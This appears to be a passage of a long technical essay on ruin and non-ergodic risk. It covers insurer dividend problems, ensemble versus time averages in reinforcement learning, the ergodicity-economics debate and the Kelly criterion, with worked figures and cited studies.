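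Chen notes that regulators may require an insurer to stay solvent over a set period with, say, 99% probability. The fire insurer meets that standard over ten expected claims, although it is more likely than not to fail eventually. The probability of ruin can keep rising for a very long time. For Thorin and Wikstad's insurer with Pareto claims and a surplus of 100, it is 3.6% within 100 expected claims, 20% within 1,000, 37% within 10,000 and 48% with no time limit.

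There is still a case for the shorter period. No real insurer lasts forever, and Chen treats the ultimate probability mainly as an upper limit that is easier to calculate. A regulator can also repeat the test every year using the insurer's current surplus, and demand more capital when losses have reduced it. The one-period figure is much less informative if nobody repeats the test.

### De Finetti's dividend problem

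In the Cramér–Lundberg model, the surplus of an insurer that avoids ruin grows without limit. Hernández and Junca (2018), in *Optimal dividend payments under a time of ruin constraint*, call this unrealistic and explain that it led researchers to study an insurer's performance as well as its safety. In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked how an insurer should pay dividends to maximise their expected discounted total before ruin. In reinforcement learning terms, each dividend is a reward, the discounted total is the return, and ruin is the end of the episode.

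De Finetti solved the problem for a surplus that moves up or down by 1 at each step, like the gambler's money. He found that the best policy is to pay out everything above a fixed level, called a barrier, and nothing below it (Loeffen, 2008, *On Optimality of the Barrier Strategy in de Finetti's Dividend Problem*). For the gambler who wins 60% of bets, with a discount factor of 0.99 per bet, the best barrier is $9. If the gambler starts with $9 and never withdraws money, the chance of ruin is 2.6%. Withdrawing every dollar above $9 makes ruin certain, after about 517 bets on average.

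A barrier is also best in the Cramér–Lundberg model with exponential claims, and Loeffen proved the same for a wide class of other claim distributions, including the Pareto. But a barrier isn't always best. *Optimal Dividend Problem* (2020) restates Hans Gerber's result that the general solution is a band strategy, in which ranges of surplus where the insurer pays dividends can alternate with ranges where it saves. The surplus after dividends still has an upper limit, which makes ruin certain.

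### Why the best policy ends in ruin

Suppose the owners of the insurer with exponential claims and a premium rate of 1.1 discount future dividends at 1% per unit of time. If the insurer keeps a unit of surplus instead of paying it out, the owners receive it later, when it is worth less to them, but it reduces the risk of a ruin that would end all their dividends. That protection is valuable when the surplus is small. Each further unit protects less than the one before, while the cost of waiting remains 1% per unit of time. The benefit and the cost balance at a surplus of about 7, which is the best barrier.

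The barrier must be finite because future profits have a limited value. The insurer earns 0.1 per unit of time on average, which is worth at most 10 at a 1% discount rate, even if it continues forever. Holding back a surplus of 1,000 would cost the owners about 10 per unit of time, so keeping it all can't be worthwhile. Schmidli, in *Optimisation Problems in Non-Life Insurance*, uses a bound of this kind to prove that there is a highest surplus at which paying no dividends can be the best choice.

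With a barrier at 7, any single claim larger than 7 ruins the insurer, whatever its history. If claims are exponential, each has a probability of e^(−7), about 1 in 1,100, of exceeding 7. The chance of surviving n claims is therefore at most (1 − 1/1,100)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. A cluster of ordinary claims usually causes ruin much sooner, and the average time to ruin from the barrier is about 39 time units.

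This argument does not apply to an insurer that pays no dividends. Its surplus tends to grow, so ruining it takes an increasingly large claim, and the probability of such a claim falls fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving forever. Dividends remove that growth, so the probability stops falling and the insurer is in the same position as the robot on the direct route.

More patient owners keep a larger surplus, as the figures below for the same insurer show. Each row assumes the insurer starts at the barrier.

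| Discount rate per unit of time | Best barrier | Average time to ruin | Probability of ruin if it never paid dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 91% |
| 1% | 7 | 39 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 5,400 | 2% |

With dividends, the probability of ruin is 100% in every row. A discount factor close enough to 1 makes the safe route best for the robot, but no positive discount rate makes it best for an insurer never to pay dividends, because its owners would then earn nothing. They can collect their reward only by withdrawing money that protects the firm.

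A short record of dividends also favours the more fragile insurer. Suppose two insurers of this type each start with a surplus of 43, one with a barrier of 7 and the other with a barrier of 43. The first pays out 36 immediately. After 100 units of time it has paid about 47 on average and has most likely failed, while the second has paid about 17. The second takes roughly 400 units of time to catch up, but it pays about 590 on average over its whole life, compared with 48 for the first.

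### Owners and policyholders

The owners' choice can still be rational. At a discount rate of 1%, the insurer with a barrier of 7 is worth 45 to them, and the one with a barrier of 43 is worth 16. They may have better uses for the money or expect something else to end the business anyway, and a discount rate can represent either. The owners also keep the dividends they have received if the insurer fails, so its failure doesn't ruin them. Hernández and Junca note that the opposite extreme is no more attractive, since minimising the probability of ruin means paying no dividends.

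Ruin is final partly because the model does not let the owners put money back in. At a 1% discount rate and a barrier of 7, an insurer whose surplus has fallen to zero is still worth about 1.4 to its owners. With exponential claims, the claim that causes ruin exceeds the remaining surplus by 1 on average, and by less than 1.4 about three times out of four. So owners with enough cash would often do better to pay the shortfall and keep the insurer running.

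The more serious objection is that de Finetti's objective counts only what the owners receive. When an insurer fails, someone with a valid claim doesn't get paid in full, and the objective leaves out that loss. In the row with a 10% discount rate, the best barrier is zero, so the insurer passes every premium to its owners and defaults on the first claim. The same is true at any discount rate above about 4.9% per unit of time. This policy correctly solves the mathematical problem, but nobody would knowingly buy insurance from a firm that followed it.

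The robot whose reward left out injuries to the crowd had the same fault. More patient owners help the policyholders a little, but only by delaying the default.

### Putting a price or a limit on ruin

One remedy is to charge the owners for the loss. Marciniak (2016) adds a penalty at ruin that increases with the shortfall, the unpaid part of the final claim, and finds the conditions under which a single barrier remains the best policy. The effect can be small. For the insurer with exponential claims and a 1% discount rate, subtracting the whole shortfall from the objective, discounted like the dividends, raises the best barrier only from 7.0 to 7.7 and the average time to ruin from 39 units to about 46. At a 10% discount rate, the best barrier is still zero, and the insurer would keep a surplus only if the penalty exceeded 1.1 times the average shortfall.

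Hernández and Junca instead require the insurer's expected discounted lifetime to be at least as long as that of a firm certain to survive for a chosen time T. This is stricter than requiring an average lifetime of T, because discounting gives extra weight to early failures. Their example has a premium rate of 1.3, one claim of mean size 1 per unit of time, and a discount rate of 10%. Without the constraint, the best barrier is 0.8, less than one average claim. With T set to 20, an insurer with a surplus below 4.23 can't meet the requirement even if it never pays a dividend.

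Their formulas also show how much the constraint costs the owners of an insurer that can meet it. Starting with a surplus of 10, the unconstrained insurer pays out 9.2 immediately and then survives for about 2 units of time on average. With T set to 20, the barrier rises to about 7 and the average lifetime to about 52 units, roughly 25 times as long. The value to the owners falls by about a third, from 11.2 to 7.7. Ruin remains certain because the constrained solution is still a fixed barrier.

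Junca, Moreno-Franco and colleagues describe certain ruin as "rather an undesirable conclusion" in *Optimality of Refraction Strategies for a Constrained Dividend Problem* (2018), and they limit how fast the insurer can pay dividends. For many types of claims, the best policy is then to pay at the maximum rate whenever the surplus is above a threshold and to pay nothing below it. This policy avoids certain ruin only if the limit is below the insurer's average profit. The insurer with a premium rate of 1.1 earns an average profit of 0.1 per unit of time. If dividends can't exceed 0.05, its surplus still tends to grow when it is above the threshold, and the insurer has some chance of surviving forever. If the limit is above 0.1, the surplus tends to fall whenever it is above the threshold, and ruin is certain again. Junca and colleagues also solve versions of the problem with a constraint on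 the time of ruin and with a reward or penalty when ruin occurs.

A direct limit on the probability of ruin has a stronger effect. *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models* (2020) studies insurers that must keep this probability below a chosen level while paying dividends. A fixed barrier cannot meet this limit, because it makes ruin certain. The insurer must permanently keep some of its profits so that its surplus can continue to grow.

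*On the Optimal Dividend Problem for a Spectrally Negative Lévy Process* considers owners who must cover every shortfall themselves. The policyholders then always receive their money, so the owners can no longer gain by leaving a claim unpaid. This works only as long as the owners can afford to pay, which the model assumes.

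## Averages over many runs and averages over one long run

The robot in the crowd and the insurer that pays dividends both fail at a particular moment. A gamble can also gradually ruin nearly everyone who keeps playing it, even while the players' average wealth rises. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, whose standard objective is an average over possible runs. It has also led to a long dispute between a group of physicists and several economists.

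### Two averages

Imagine a table of rewards with one row for each run of a policy and one column for each step. The ensemble average for step t is the average down column t as the number of runs N grows without limit:

(reward at step t in run 1 + … + reward at step t in run N) / N

This is the expected reward at step t. The time average runs along a single row, as the number of steps T grows without limit:

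(reward at step 1 + … + reward at step T) / T

Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if, with probability 1, the two averages agree for every run and at every step. This condition is strict because it requires the expected reward to be the same at every step. They also define asymptotic ergodicity, which only requires the expected reward to approach the time average as the number of steps grows.

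### The coin game

The best-known example comes from Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory. A player starts with 100 points and bets everything on a fair coin in every round. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05.

Two rounds have four equally likely outcomes. Two heads leave the player with 225 points, a head and a tail in either order leave 90, and two tails leave 36. The average is 110.25, or 5% growth per round, but the player loses points in three of the four outcomes. The outcome with two heads accounts for more than half of the total points across all four.

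One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9. A typical player gets about as many heads as tails, so typical wealth falls by 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Players with more than 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 25% |
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about 10^23 | about 10^−21 | about 1 in 7,000 |

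The share of players who are ahead jumps around at first but eventually falls towards zero. After three rounds it is half, because two heads are then enough to be ahead. After 100 rounds, more than half of the average comes from players who tossed at least 71 heads. About 1 player in 62,000 tosses that many, and a player with exactly 71 heads has about 117 million points. Someone who watches a few hundred players will probably see no one who does that well and measure an average far below 13,150.

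If the reward is the change in wealth, its expected value grows from 5 points in the first round to 626 in the hundredth, and it keeps growing. Along a single run, the player's total loss approaches 100 points, so the time average of the reward approaches zero as the number of rounds increases. The gap between the two averages therefore grows the longer the game lasts.

The two averages agree when wealth is measured on a logarithmic scale. Each toss adds either ln 1.5 or ln 0.6 to the logarithm of wealth, however rich the player is. The average change is about −0.053 per toss, both across many players and along one long run. Changes in log wealth are therefore ergodic in this game, although changes in wealth are not.

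Players can get closer to the average over many runs by pooling their wealth. If two players toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after every round, their typical loss shrinks to about 0.2% a round. Three players who do this typically gain about 1.6% a round. The average over many runs is therefore a reasonable guide for a group that keeps pooling its results, but a bad one for somebody who plays alone.

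### Why a single ruin state is different

Baumann and colleagues treat the destroyed robot as another case of non-ergodic reward, but one of their theorems shows that it differs from the coin game in an important way.

The theorem concerns Markov chains, processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Suppose the chain has finitely many states and is a unichain, meaning that every run eventually enters the same set of states and never leaves it. Suppose also that runs do not lock into a fixed cycle within that set. The probability of being in each state then converges to a value that does not depend on where the run began, so the expected reward converges too. By a law of large numbers, the average reward along almost every single run converges to the same value as the expected reward. The reward process is therefore asymptotically ergodic.

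The robot on the direct route has two states, working and destroyed. Every run eventually reaches "destroyed" and stays there, so the theorem applies. The expected reward is 89.1 points on the first trip, about 54 on the fiftieth, 12 on the two-hundredth and almost zero on the thousandth. The time average is also zero, so the two long-run averages agree. The direct route does not meet the strict definition of ergodicity only because its early expected rewards are above zero.

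For the robot, the mistake is to read the 89 points from the first trip as a long-run average. A long enough test corrects this if the destroyed robots stay in the data, but in the coin game a longer test makes the average more misleading. The theorem doesn't cover the coin game because the possible rewards grow with wealth and have no upper limit.

The long-run average criterion gives the direct route a score of zero, but it still makes staking everything on the coin look best. This is because it takes the expectation over runs before letting the number of steps grow. Baumann and colleagues point out that taking the expectation removes the randomness.

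When a process can end in more than one way, the ensemble average may not match the long-run average of any single run. The gambler who starts with $2, wins 60% of $1 bets and never stops playing has a 56% chance of avoiding ruin. A gambler who avoids ruin gains $0.20 a bet in the long run, and one who is ruined gains nothing. The ensemble average approaches about $0.11 a bet, which no single gambler gets in the long run. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a robot that might work in a small town or a big city, where the chances of destruction differ. A policy chosen for its average result across the two places may not be the best in either.

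A process can be ergodic even when its total reward varies widely. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability at each step, and classes it as non-ergodic because the variance of the total grows without limit. But the time average is the total divided by the number of steps, and it tends to zero, which is also the expected reward. The process is ergodic under the theorems in the 2026 paper.

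### Learning agents in the coin game

In the 2023 experiments, Baumann and colleagues let an agent choose what fraction of its wealth to stake. The reward was the change in wealth. They trained the agent for 100,000 episodes using default settings for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They then ran the finished policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each.

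The median run ended with 0.00025 of the original 100 points. The mean was 115, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would have recorded a small gain. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,010 because the larger sample included a few runs with enormous gains. They think similar wins during training taught PPO to value large stakes too highly. PPO still did much better than a player who stakes everything, whose median result would be practically zero.

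*Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* (Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, 2026) uses gambles to test which average an agent is maximising. In the first task, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, while a risky one doubles or halves it. An agent that maximises expected wealth should take the risk until the chance of halving reaches 53%, while one that maximises long-run growth should switch to the safe action at 37%. The two kinds of agent should choose differently between 37% and 53%, so an agent's choice in that range shows which average it has learned to maximise.

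They trained 40 agents at each setting for 10,000 episodes, using a small neural network to estimate the value of each action. Agents that made one decision per episode switched close to 53%. When an episode repeated the decision several times and carried the wealth forward, the switching point soon moved towards 37%.

In the second task, the agent chose how much of its wealth to invest in a gamble that multiplied the stake by 3 or by 0.2. When the two outcomes are equally likely, investing everything gives the highest expected wealth, but investing 37.5% gives the fastest long-run growth. Verbruggen and colleagues trained 20 agents per setting for 100,000 episodes, with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds in each. Here too, agents trained on single rounds invested close to all or nothing, while those trained on longer episodes came close to the growth-maximising fraction. Training one agent to handle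 every probability of winning was harder to stabilise and needed longer episodes.

Repetition doesn't change which policy has the highest expected wealth, so it is not obvious why it should help. Over 20 rounds at even odds, investing everything multiplies expected wealth by about 12,000, far more than any smaller stake. But most of that figure comes from runs with 19 or 20 wins, and only about 1 run in 50,000 has that many. An agent that always invested everything would see about two such runs in its entire training. Verbruggen and colleagues rely on this when they argue that typical outcomes dominate an agent's experience when episodes are long.

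The remedy therefore depends on the agent seeing few jackpots. A learner that estimated expected wealth accurately would go back to investing everything, and rare wins seem to have pushed PPO towards large stakes. The training settings may also have contributed to the first task's result, since the learning rate was 0.8 in that task and 0.001 in the second.

### Transforming the reward

A more direct remedy is to change what the agent maximises. An ergodicity transformation is a function of wealth, or of the return so far, whose step-to-step changes have the same average across many runs as along one long run. In the coin game, this function is the logarithm. The agent still maximises an expected value with an ordinary learning algorithm, but its reward is now the change in log wealth, so a higher expected reward means faster long-run growth. The best fixed fraction of wealth to stake is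 then a quarter.

A designer often doesn't know how the rewards arise, so Baumann and colleagues developed a way to learn the transformation from data. They first record a run and estimate v(u), the variance of the next change when the return stands at u. The transformation is

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u), taken up to x

The transformation shrinks changes where they tend to be large and stretches them where they tend to be small, so that their variance is about the same everywhere. In the coin game, the size of a change is proportional to wealth, so √v(u) is proportional to u. Integrating 1/√v(u) therefore gives a logarithm, which is the right function here, and no one has to choose it in advance.

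| Reward used to train PPO | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in the learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

Each row comes from 100 runs of 1,000 rounds. Both transformed rewards turned a losing policy into a winning one, but the learned stakes were not quite the best, since always staking a quarter would give a median of about 50,000. Results varied between training runs, and some agents got stuck at staking nothing.

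The transformation has to suit the process. Baumann and colleagues also tried an exponential function common in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, which penalises variable returns. The agents learned never to bet when the function was in its cautious form, and the numbers became too large for the computer when it was in its risk-seeking form.

They also tested the learned transformation on two standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and steering a jointed arm to a target. They lengthened the pole or part of the arm between training and testing. Over five training runs, the transformation helped slightly with the pole and much more with the arm, where the standard algorithm scored close to the minimum. This is evidence that the policies work better on a changed machine. It is weaker evidence about long-run survival, although the pole test ran twice as long as the training episodes.

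In their 2026 paper, Baumann and colleagues review another approach, which leaves the reward alone and changes the objective to

(1 − λ) × expected return + λ × growth rate

The algorithm estimates the growth rate from the geometric mean over a sliding window of recent steps. With λ set to 1, it learns to win the coin game. It works only when the agent has a fixed list of actions, and the designer must choose λ and the length of the window.

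Researchers have so far tried these methods only in fairly simple environments. The learned transformation depends only on the return, though the right function could also depend on the agent's situation. It also requires a record of returns before training on them can start, which rules out algorithms that update after every step, and it can't account for dangers missing from that record. Researchers also have no agreed measure of how far a typical benchmark departs from ergodicity, so it is hard to know where the problem is serious.

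### The quarrel with economics

Peters believes the coin game exposes a mistake at the foundation of economics. In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, he wrote that expected utility theory and its descendants "make an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Expected utility theory is the standard economic account of choice under risk. It gives each outcome a subjective value, called its utility, and recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

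In the seventeenth century, Pascal and Fermat compared gambles by expected wealth. People did not choose that way, so in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that they maximise the expected value of some curved function of wealth. As the London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* explains, this did not explain where the curve comes from. Peters's group derives the curve from the way wealth changes over time. A person whose wealth compounds should act as if utility were logarithmic, because that makes wealth grow fastest, and no psychological explanation is needed.

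Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann set out the central argument in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014). Expected wealth was a poor starting point for a theory of individual choice because it generally does not describe what happens to one person over time. They propose starting instead from a person who wants their wealth to grow. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), by Peters and Alexander Adamou, extends this to other kinds of growth, each with a matching utility function. People whose utility function does not fit their circumstances will end up poorer. The approach's strength is that it predicts a particular attitude to risk in advance, whereas expected utility theory usually has to estimate one from people's choices.

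Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory assumes nothing about time. It ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and it applies just as well to a choice that someone makes only once. It does not require anyone to receive the average utility, either over time or across parallel copies of themselves. In their classic justifications, Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage derived expected utility from conditions on consistent choice, without mentioning ergodicity.

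They also give an example in which the growth rate makes a strange recommendation. Someone has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that last three rounds:

- Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a small fraction of a cent.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. It leaves $10 million with a probability of about 99.97%, and otherwise practically nothing.

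Process A has the higher average growth rate because the rare loss in B is so extreme that it outweighs the gains on a logarithmic scale. Nearly everyone would still choose B. Growth rates describe what happens when a gamble goes on for long enough, and three rounds are far too few for a 1-in-10,000 disaster to become likely. The example shows that a growth rate can't be the right criterion at every horizon, but it doesn't undermine the advice about a thousand coin tosses.

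Doctor and colleagues are right that expected utility theory doesn't assume ergodicity. Without that assumption, the theory still implies that a person with logarithmic utility would refuse to stake everything on the coin. Peters's criticism fits reinforcement learning better, since the usual objective there is expected return with no utility function. Even so, expected return is a legitimate objective for a designer who cares about the average over many separate runs.

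Peters (2020) replied in the same journal, and the argument has continued. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification". Hulme, Peters and colleagues published a reply in 2023 that includes a more detailed analysis of the coin game.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares expected utility theory with growth maximisation on a standard investment problem. The two lead to the same portfolio only if the investor has logarithmic utility. Under expected utility theory, an investor three times as risk-averse as that should put a third as much into the risky asset, whereas growth maximisation gives every investor the same portfolio.

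Toda then poses a problem with three periods, youth, middle age and retirement, in which a person earns income and decides how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Ordinary economic theory can solve it once someone specifies the person's preferences. Toda sees no way for growth maximisation to solve it, because the theory doesn't explain why anyone would spend money before the end. Doctor and colleagues make a similar point about people who want to avoid a temporary fall in income or to spend more while raising children. This gap is serious, but the charge of pseudoscience is harder to defend, because Toda accepts that growth maximisation yields a testable prediction for the investment problem, and experimenters have tested another of its predictions.

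### Do people adjust to the kind of gamble?

If people try to make their wealth grow, their attitude to risk should depend on whether gains and losses add or multiply. Wealth grows fastest for a risk-neutral person when each gamble adds or subtracts a fixed sum, and for a person with logarithmic utility when each gamble multiplies wealth. Experimenters measure risk aversion with a parameter, η, which is 0 for risk neutrality and 1 for logarithmic utility, so η should rise from 0 to 1 when the gambles change from additive to multiplicative.

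Meder, Rabe and colleagues (*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, 2021) tested 18 people in a brain scanner on two days. Participants began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They watched nine images change their wealth, by fixed sums on one day and by fixed proportions on the other, and then made 312 choices between pairs of images. At the end of each day, the computer picked 10 of the chosen gambles at random and applied them to the participant's money.

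The estimated η rose by 1.00 on average, with a 95% credible interval of 0.83 to 1.17. The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. In the choices where a risk-neutral person and one with logarithmic utility would disagree, participants took the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted. But they also took it 49% of the time on the additive day, when the theory predicts they would mostly avoid it.

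Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of the study because its analysis treated each choice as if the participant received the result immediately, when only the final payout counted. They also argued that multiplicative gambles are harder to judge, and that people tend to avoid options with unclear odds or complicated arithmetic. Participants could therefore look more risk-averse on the multiplicative day even if they valued money the same way.

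Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) ran further experiments with hypothetical choices in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*. Multiplicative gambles made people more cautious only when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that the caution came from a rule of thumb more than from a calculation.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), including Peters, repeated the test with 58 people in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, and registered the design and main analyses beforehand. To address the earlier criticisms, they kept each participant's wealth on the screen and updated it after each of the 160 choices per session. Participants learned the images about equally well in both sessions. All 58 had higher estimated risk aversion under multiplicative gambles, and the predicted values of 0 and 1 fitted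 the results far better than a single fixed value for each person did. The unanimity is a little less striking than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the group's average.

People also differed from one another in ways the growth theory doesn't predict. Those who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. The experiment also doesn't rule out an economist's explanation. Skjold and colleagues tested a rival model that applies a fixed utility function to wealth after each choice, but someone with a fixed utility for the final payout could still treat the two sessions differently. In the additive session, the stake in one gamble is only a small part of the total from 160 choices, which can make a cautious person almost neutral about each gamble.

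## The Kelly criterion and bets that compound

A player who stakes everything on every toss of Peters's coin will almost certainly lose nearly all their money, but one who stakes a quarter of their money on each toss will make a profit. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake on a favourable bet in 1956.

### Deriving the Kelly fraction

An even-money bet gains $1 for each dollar staked if it wins and loses the dollar if it doesn't. Suppose a bettor wins with probability p, loses with probability q = 1 − p, and always stakes the same fraction f of current wealth. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over many bets the shares of wins and losses approach p and q, so the growth rate, the average change per bet in the logarithm of wealth, approaches

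g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f)

This is also the expected change in log wealth from a single bet. A bettor who maximises expected log wealth one bet at a time therefore gets the fastest long-run growth as well. The slope of g is p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f), which is zero when

f = p − q

The slope falls steadily as f rises, so this is the only maximum. For a bet that pays b dollars per dollar staked, *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) gives f = (bp − q)/b, the expected profit per dollar divided by the odds.

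For an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the Kelly fraction is 20% of wealth. At that stake, wealth grows by about 2% a bet and typically doubles every 34 bets. Growth stops at a stake of about 39% and is slightly negative at 40%, even though every bet is still favourable. Five bets at 40% typically bring three wins and two losses, which multiply wealth by 1.4³ × 0.6², or 0.988.

The table shows what happens to $1 over 100 of these bets.

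| Fraction staked | Growth per bet | Average wealth | Median wealth | Bettors who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $7.24 | $4.50 | 94% |
| 20% | 2.0% | $50.50 | $7.49 | 82% |
| 40% | −0.2% | $2,200 | $0.78 | 46% |
| 60% | −8.1% | $83,500 | $0.0002 | 9% |
| 100% | total loss | $83 million | $0 | about 1 in 10^22 |

### Staking everything

Average wealth is highest in the last row, where bettors stake everything. Their expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 with each bet, or about 6.2 over ten bets, but only the 0.6% who win all ten have any money left. Each of these winners has 1,024 times the starting amount, and averaging that with the zero wealth of everyone else gives 6.2. This average equals the best result a Kelly bettor could get, which would also require winning all ten bets.

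The number of bets doesn't change which stake gives the highest expected wealth. Thorp argues that each bet adds, on average, 20% of the amount staked, so expected final wealth is the starting amount plus 20% of the sum of the expected stakes. Staking everything every time maximizes that sum. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, which applies the same model to lineages of organisms in uncertain environments, also notes that the result holds for any time horizon.

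The delivery robot is different because its reward per trip stays fixed while its chance of survival shrinks. A bettor who stakes everything has a much higher chance of losing it all, 40% on each bet, but each win doubles the bettor's wealth, so expected wealth grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per bet. The expected gain from staking everything is larger than the Kelly bettor's on the first bet and on every later one, so no discount factor reverses the ranking either. A longer test corrects the error when rewards add up, but not when they compound.

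A real test has a limited number of bettors, so the average it measures can be far from the expected value. Among 1,000 people who stake everything, about six will still have money after ten bets, and the measured average will probably be near the true 6.2. After 20 bets, the expected value has risen to 38, but there is a 96% chance that everyone is broke and the measured average is zero. In the other 4% of tests, usually one winner with about a million times the starting amount pulls the average above 1,000. The median is more useful because it falls to zero after only two bets, when 64% of the bettors are already broke.

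### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly's (1956) paper on communication, *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, describes a gambler with a private wire that delivers baseball results before the bookmakers know them, though sometimes with errors. If the wire is right 60% of the time, the gambler's wealth can grow by at most 0.029 doublings per bet. This equals the rate, in bits per game, at which the wire transmits information in Claude Shannon's theory.

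Kelly accepted that staking everything on every bet maximises expected wealth, but pointed out that a gambler who did this indefinitely would go broke with probability one. A gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of someone staking any other fixed fraction on the same bets and stay ahead.

The result holds only if the gambler can reinvest winnings and vary the stakes. Kelly gives the counterexample of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected payoff, because his winnings add up instead of multiplying. In Kelly's account, the logarithm appears because log wealth is what adds up over repeated bets, which lets the law of large numbers apply; it has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. Kelly conceded that if the game stopped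 after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler weighed a fortune against being broke.

Kelly had compared only strategies that bet a fixed fraction of the gambler's money. Breiman's 1961 paper *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* extended the comparison to strategies that change the stake in response to earlier results. Its theorems assume that the same game is repeated independently and that the gambler can divide money without limit.

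One theorem compares the Kelly bettor's wealth with a rival's. With probability one, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges to a finite limit, and that limit is zero if the rival's shortfalls in expected log growth add up without limit. A second theorem compares how long strategies take to reach a target fortune in a favourable game. For a very large target, the Kelly strategy's expected time is as short as any other's. For smaller targets it can be longer, but only by a limited number of bets, however the rival plays. The second theorem requires that the possible changes in log wealth are not all multiples of one number, a condition most ordinary games meet.

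Breiman's proof also shows that, in a game of any length, the average ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is never more than 1. A rival therefore has at most a 1 in 10 chance of finishing with ten times as much as the Kelly bettor. A bettor who stakes everything and wins ten times in a row has about 165 times as much as a Kelly bettor on the same tosses. That happens 0.6% of the time, and otherwise the bettor has nothing, so the average ratio is exactly 1, even though staking everything gives a much larger expected wealth.

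In a short game, some goals call for a strategy other than Kelly. Thorp's extreme example is a bettor who needs to turn $1 into $1,024 in ten even-money bets, which is possible only by staking everything each time. Breiman found the strategy with the best chance of reaching a chosen sum within a fixed number of coin tosses, and proved that the Kelly strategy's chance approaches that best chance as the number of tosses grows.

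It can take many bets for the Kelly bettor to pull ahead. After one toss of the 60% coin, anyone who staked more than 20% is ahead of the Kelly bettor 60% of the time. After 100 tosses, someone who stakes 40% is still ahead 13% of the time, despite having a negative growth rate. With a smaller edge, it takes far longer. Thorp considers a coin that wins 51% of the time, for which the Kelly fraction is 2%. After 10,000 bets, the Kelly bettor has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who staked 1% or 3%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reaches a similar conclusion about risky business ventures and undiversified speculative investments, but finds that a moderate number of plays can be enough when the risk is low.

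### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson denied that the Kelly strategy is best, though he conceded at the start of his 1979 article, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, that a Kelly bettor will beat someone with other tastes for risk with a probability that approaches certainty as the number of bets grows. He had made his main argument in 1971, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*. If a person's utility is proportional to some power of wealth, the Kelly strategy is not optimal for any number of bets and never becomes a good approximation to the optimum.

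The 60% coin shows how this can be true. Suppose a cautious person's utility is −1 divided by wealth. At the Kelly stake, the average of 1/wealth after one bet on $1 is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, the same as without betting, and it stays at 1 after any number of bets. This person is therefore indifferent between the Kelly strategy and never betting, although the Kelly strategy would almost surely make them rich. Their best stake is about 10%, which they value as highly as a certain gain of 1% per bet. Over 100 bets, that is equivalent to multiplying their wealth by 2.8 for certain.

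The cause is a few very bad runs. In 2.7% of runs, a Kelly bettor wins 50 or fewer of the 100 flips and ends with at most 13 cents of each starting dollar. These runs contribute more than half of the average of 1/wealth. This person's expected utility therefore depends as heavily on rare disasters as expected wealth does on rare jackpots. Samuelson made a simpler version of this point in *Risk and Uncertainty* in 1963, arguing that a virtually certain gain is not completely certain, and that the improbable loss will be very large if it happens.

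Samuelson's objection does little to justify staking everything. Someone bolder than the log maximiser, whose utility is the square root of wealth, would stake 38% on the coin, just below the point where growth stops. *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* places gamblers on a single scale of risk preference, from one who takes no risk, through the log maximiser, to one who maximises expected wealth and puts everything on a single horse. On the 60% coin, everyone on this scale with any aversion to risk holds something back, and Samuelson's dispute with Kelly is about how much they should hold back.

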